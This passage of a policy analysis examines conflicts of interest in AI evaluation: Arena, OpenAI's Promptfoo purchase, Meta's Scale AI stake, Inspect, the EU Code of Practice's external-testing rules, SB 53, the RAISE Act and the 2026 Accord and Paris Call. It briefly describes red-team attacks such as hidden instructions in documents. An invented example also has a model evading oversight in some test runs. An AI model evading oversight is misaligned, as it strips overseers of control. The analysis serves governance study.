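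Nobody has shown that a payment changed a rating. The evidence of unequal treatment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from before Arena sold evaluations, so sales can't explain it. Sponsorship might, but a simpler explanation is that large developers asked for more and a small academic team agreed. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up through such concessions. Arena should worry more about these concessions than about bribes, because a company with $100 million in sales receives many more requests from people it wants to please. If Arena published each large customer's share of revenue, readers could watch for a link between payments and treatment.

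### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Its software lets a business test an AI application before customers use it. A bank with a customer service chatbot, for example, can describe what the chatbot must never do. The software then generates attacks, sends them to the chatbot and grades the answers. Typical attacks try to extract private data or hide instructions in a document the chatbot reads. Part of the software is free and open source, so anyone may read, change and share that code.

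OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions, but did not disclose the price. It said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) puts Promptfoo's earlier value at $119 million, while SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts it at $86 million. Both figures are based on PitchBook data.

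OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and would continue the open-source project. In the announcement, it did not promise to keep supporting other developers' models or to treat them equally. The omission is notable because many customers use Promptfoo to compare models or to test applications that combine several.

As owner, OpenAI could influence such tests by choosing default attacks that its own models handle well, letting support for rivals' models fall behind, or making one of its own models the standard grader. None of this would require dishonesty, because OpenAI's engineers will naturally test new features on OpenAI's models first and will know about new attacks before other developers do. Suppose a business runs 500 default attacks, and OpenAI's model fails 10 while a competitor's fails 25. If OpenAI had already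 trained its model on 300 of those attacks, the comparison would be a poor guide to how the two models handle attacks that neither had seen.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done any of this. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an investor research note, reports that Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and many others. Sacra expects the main damage to be to customers' trust, and expects some large companies to move to suppliers that no model developer owns. OpenAI could reassure customers fairly easily by committing to equal support and publishing changes to the default attacks before it uses them internally.

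A business that uses Promptfoo within Frontier will test OpenAI's agents with OpenAI's software on OpenAI's platform. The results may be accurate and useful for fixing faults, but this testing is close to in-house review, so the business shouldn't present the results to a regulator as independent. An outside evaluator could still use Promptfoo and remain independent if it chose its own attacks and checked a sample of the grades by hand.

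### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI became known for selling labelled data to companies that train AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2024 it began publishing the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on questions that Scale keeps secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts leaderboards like these, where a private company curates the test, with Arena's, which depends on the public. Outsiders can't see the whole evaluation in either case.

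In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, a company that ranked Meta's models. The shares carried no votes, which limited Meta's formal power, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI and kept a seat on Scale's board.

This tie is much closer than any Arena has with its customers. Meta could benefit if Scale's staff chose subjects in which Meta's models did well, or if someone who had seen the secret questions helped prepare Meta's training data. Scale's older business of selling training data creates the same risk with every client, because Scale also writes the tests and has to keep the two separate. Whether Meta's 49% non-voting stake amounts to control under AEF-1 is arguable, but Scale would find it harder to defend its independence than Tern Labs, in which the developer had no shares or board seat.

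There is no public evidence that Meta has influenced a Scale ranking. But after the purchase, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale, presumably because they didn't want a competitor's partner to see what data they were buying. A leaderboard can suffer similarly if developers stop cooperating with it. OpenAI was also reportedly interested in buying Goodfire, which would have raised the same issues about an evaluator that works inside the company.

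### Inspect and the limits of open code

In May 2024, AISI released its own testing software, Inspect, which is free and open source. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them (which can include tools such as a web browser), and a rule for scoring the result. Inspect runs the test on models from many developers and logs in detail what each model received, what it answered and how the software scored it.

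AISI sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to favour one. As the owner, it can still choose which features to add and what the default settings are. If it made a bad decision, other people could copy the code, correct it and keep developing it without AISI's permission. The open part of Promptfoo can be copied in the same way, so if OpenAI neglected rivals' models, another company could maintain a separate version. That company would need money and engineers to keep up, and it couldn't copy any service that runs only on OpenAI's computers.

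Open code also lets readers check the scoring. With the code and the full logs, anyone could have found the grading errors that OpenAI's staff caught in the 2025 exchange with Anthropic. Two evaluators who use the same version of Inspect can rule out many accidental differences between their harnesses, which makes it easier to see why their results disagree.

Other risks remain even when the software is open. If an evaluator keeps its test questions secret, outsiders can read the scoring code but not the questions. Open code also doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, or show who paid for a test or who decided what to leave out.

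Selective reporting is the clearest example, because Arena has published the software that calculates its ratings, along with some of its votes. Anyone can use them to confirm that a set of votes produces a particular score, but not to find out whether the developer tested only that variant or chose the highest-scoring of 27. An evaluator using Inspect could also report selectively by running a test five times and publishing only the log of the run it preferred. Medical researchers register trials before they start so that others can see when a result is missing. AI evaluators could similarly register each planned test, and the number of model versions in it, with a body that doesn't sell models or depend on companies that do.

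## Laws and pledges that call for outside reviewers

METR, AISI and Arena can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A law could take that choice away, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to doing so. California and New York require large developers to publish information about their safety testing but don't require them to hire outside reviewers. Two pledges from the autumn of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call, depend on companies keeping their word.

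### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could harm people across the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not require outsiders to do any of the testing.

The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds that requirement. Developers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, and those that don't sign have to show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

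The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model before its release, in addition to their own staff. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and every signatory must consider at least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

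The first draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models in first draft of AI Code of Conduct*. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that there was later talk of removing external evaluation, but the final version kept it.

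The Code requires an independent evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free to reach its own conclusions, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. This is stricter than AEF-1, under which the only test is whether the company exercised control. Tern Labs, the hypothetical nonprofit that gets half its income from one developer, could argue that it meets AEF-1, but it could hardly deny that it depends on that developer.

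The Code's "no dependence" condition can't be literal, since the Code also calls for signatories to supply evaluators with computing power. A literal ban would exclude nearly every evaluator, because they all depend on the developer for the model. The Code sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from a signatory, and it has no specific rule on former employees or on competitors that own part of an evaluator.

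A qualified evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. These conditions are reasonable, but the developer decides which evaluators meet them.

The Code asks developers to give evaluators "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, a sufficient computing budget, and enough time, usually at least 20 business days. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This restriction would help benchmark makers such as MLCommons and Epoch keep their questions secret.

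### The two exemptions

A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

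A new flagship model will rarely meet the condition on general ability. The exemption mostly suits cheaper or smaller versions of an existing model, for which a second full evaluation would often be wasted effort.

The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve, even if no outsider has ever tested it, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can serve once it has gone through the developer's full risk assessment and the AI Office has the report, even if it skipped outside testing under the same exemption. A developer could therefore compare each model with the last and let small increases add up. Four steps of 1.5 points, each arguably negligible, make 6 points. The Code requires a wide safety margin, which should prevent this, but the developer sets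 the margin.

The second exemption applies if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may go ahead without an evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### An invented model under the rule

Halden, an invented company with a yearly turnover of €2 billion, has signed the Code. It wants to release Halden 3, a model for programmers, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The reference model is Halden 2, which went through the full process last year. Both models score 70 on a test of general ability.

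| Risk | Halden 2 | Halden 3 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 42 | 41 | Exempt |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 50 | Exempt |
| Cyberattacks | 39 | 58 | Required, because the score rose |
| Loss of control | 30 | 30 | Required, because Halden 3 can work for days without supervision, which creates a new way for harm to occur |

1. Halden publishes a call for evaluators and leaves it open for 20 business days. Tern Labs applies to do the cyber tests, but Halden is the developer that supplies half its income, so Halden has to turn it down. A security firm with no ties to Halden also applies and gets the work.
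2. The firm receives a version of Halden 3 without refusal training and tests it for another 20 business days. The search and the tests have now taken eight weeks, without counting the time to agree a contract.
3. Nobody qualified applies to test for loss of control, so Halden relies on its own staff. They see the model evade oversight in 4 of 400 runs. The true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, and Halden's limit is 3%. If Halden adds a tenth to the upper figure for the missing outsider, it gets 2.8% and can release the model. If it adds a quarter, it gets 3.2% and can't. The Code does not say how much to add.
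4. Halden sends the AI Office a report by the release date. The report includes the security firm's findings, if confidentiality terms allow, and explains why Halden chose that firm. It also has to justify the comparisons with Halden 2.
5. After the release, Halden gives other independent evaluators free access to test for cyberattacks and loss of control.

Step 4 has a gap. The Code requires a signatory to justify the absence of outside evaluators if "no independent external evaluator was involved". Halden involved one for a different risk, so it could claim that it does not have to explain its failed search for an evaluator for this risk. The AI Office should reject that reading because the duty to hire outside evaluators applies to each risk.

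The Code protects evaluators who test a model after its release better than those who test it before. The developer cannot retaliate against post-release evaluators for publishing, as long as they follow its disclosure procedure and some basic rules of conduct, and it cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. Pre-release evaluators are supposed to keep control of their findings, but existing confidentiality terms still apply, so a contract could contain a broad redaction right. The AI Office receives the developer's own report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, but the public may get only a summary.

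### The AI Office's own experts

The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, if the documents it has requested are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code, whereas AISI can only request access.

These experts must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one under investigation. The rule therefore covers competitors, a gap Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Some of the experts may come from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. Such experts are hard to find because many of the best testers have worked for a developer.

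The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Halden could be fined up to €60 million. The Code is voluntary, so the fine would be for breaching the Act, not for choosing the wrong evaluator. But a signatory that hired a dependent evaluator could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had tested its model properly. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing its experts access to a model.

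It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to question such choices. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the people who led the drafting of the chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used none can comply by saying so. The law also doesn't require the third party to be independent, so a company can comply by naming a contractor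 with close ties to it.

Companies still have some reason to disclose accurately, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the threshold, so embarrassment is probably the greater deterrent. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

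Like California, New York considered compulsory audits but settled for transparency requirements. An early version of its RAISE Act would have made large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, with access to unredacted material. Lawmakers dropped the audit from the final version. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

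Another approach is for the state to license reviewers. SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from any that lost their independence from the industry. AEF-1 gives no one the power to disqualify a reviewer. Certification under the bill would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. But a certifier that depends on developers volunteering has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies had before 2008, and a lenient certificate would be worse than none if it also weakened victims' claims in court.

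### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside reviewer, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

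The third layer requires each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The reviewer assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. For example, a filter intended to stop 60% of dangerous requests would be operating as intended if it let the other 40% through.

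Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality, and a firm could even review controls it had helped to design. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start and to submit to independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the omissions are clear from the Accord's wording.

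In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House, in its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted then that the pledge did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, the Accord has added a board committee but still does not specify either.

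The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Super Intelligence Force, which the government set up to deal with the signatories, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It can still apply pressure, and in October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Consumer law may matter more, because a company that advertised an independent audit it never had could be liable for deceiving its customers.

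In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order is odd, since the auditors will be hired up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due. The agreement sets no date for finishing an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so they may need to do little more to meet the hiring deadline.

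The Accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually belong in law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering this. Congress also has a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opens with a title on governing frontier AI.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

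The words "where appropriate" make this promise weaker than the Accord's. A company that considers outside testing inappropriate for a particular model can skip it without breaking the promise. Under the EU Code, the company would have to qualify for one of two exemptions and be ready to defend its reasons to a regulator.

| Instrument | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | If the reviewer is not independent |
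|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer | Unspecified, but the developer supplies computing and other resources | The developer has not followed the Code, and the AI Office can investigate |
| AI Office evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | The expert is ineligible |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | Unspecified | No consequence, unless the developer misleads the public |
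| White House Accord | The developer | Unspecified, in practice probably the developer | The developer has broken a promise, with no set penalty |
| Paris Call | In practice, the developer | In practice, probably the developer | No known penalty |

### Flexibility or compulsion

The industry has a reasonable case for flexible rules. Tests go out of date quickly, so a law that fixed the method could do harm. If a statute had set a low token budget for cyber tests, evaluators would have missed abilities that AISI found only with a larger one. Companies also know which of their models are new enough to deserve outside attention. Halden's eight weeks would be a long delay for a minor update, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers.

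Supporters of flexibility also argue that there are too few good evaluators, so a company under a legal deadline might hire whoever was available, and that evaluator would sign off without a real review.

interface, a European think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It wanted the Code to require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search, because guaranteed demand would give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market. The final Code is close to this. interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which the Code does not provide for, so developers still judge the independence of the people they hire.

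By a rough calculation, the shortage seems manageable. If ten developers each released three models a year that needed outside tests for all four risks, that would make 120 evaluations. At four weeks each, they would take 480 weeks of work, which about ten full-time teams could do. The teams would need more people for preparation and busy periods, and few could cover every risk, but the work would still require only a small profession.

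The critics also argue that when review is voluntary, a company with something to hide is the least likely to invite a strict reviewer. A company that does invite one can change its mind, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit a model to AISI in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

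Requiring audits by law would not be enough by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for not stating what requirements such as third-party audits depend on. An audit requirement needs people able to do the audits and an agreed meaning of "independent", or companies will formally comply without being properly reviewed.

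The case for flexible rules is strongest for test methods and timing, and much weaker for independence. New models may make a test obsolete within months, but that is no reason to let a reviewer get half its income from the company it reviews. A law could let evaluators choose the tests while a regulator kept a list of evaluators independent enough to use. The EU could add such a list to its existing rule fairly easily. American lawmakers would first have to restore the requirement that companies hire a reviewer.
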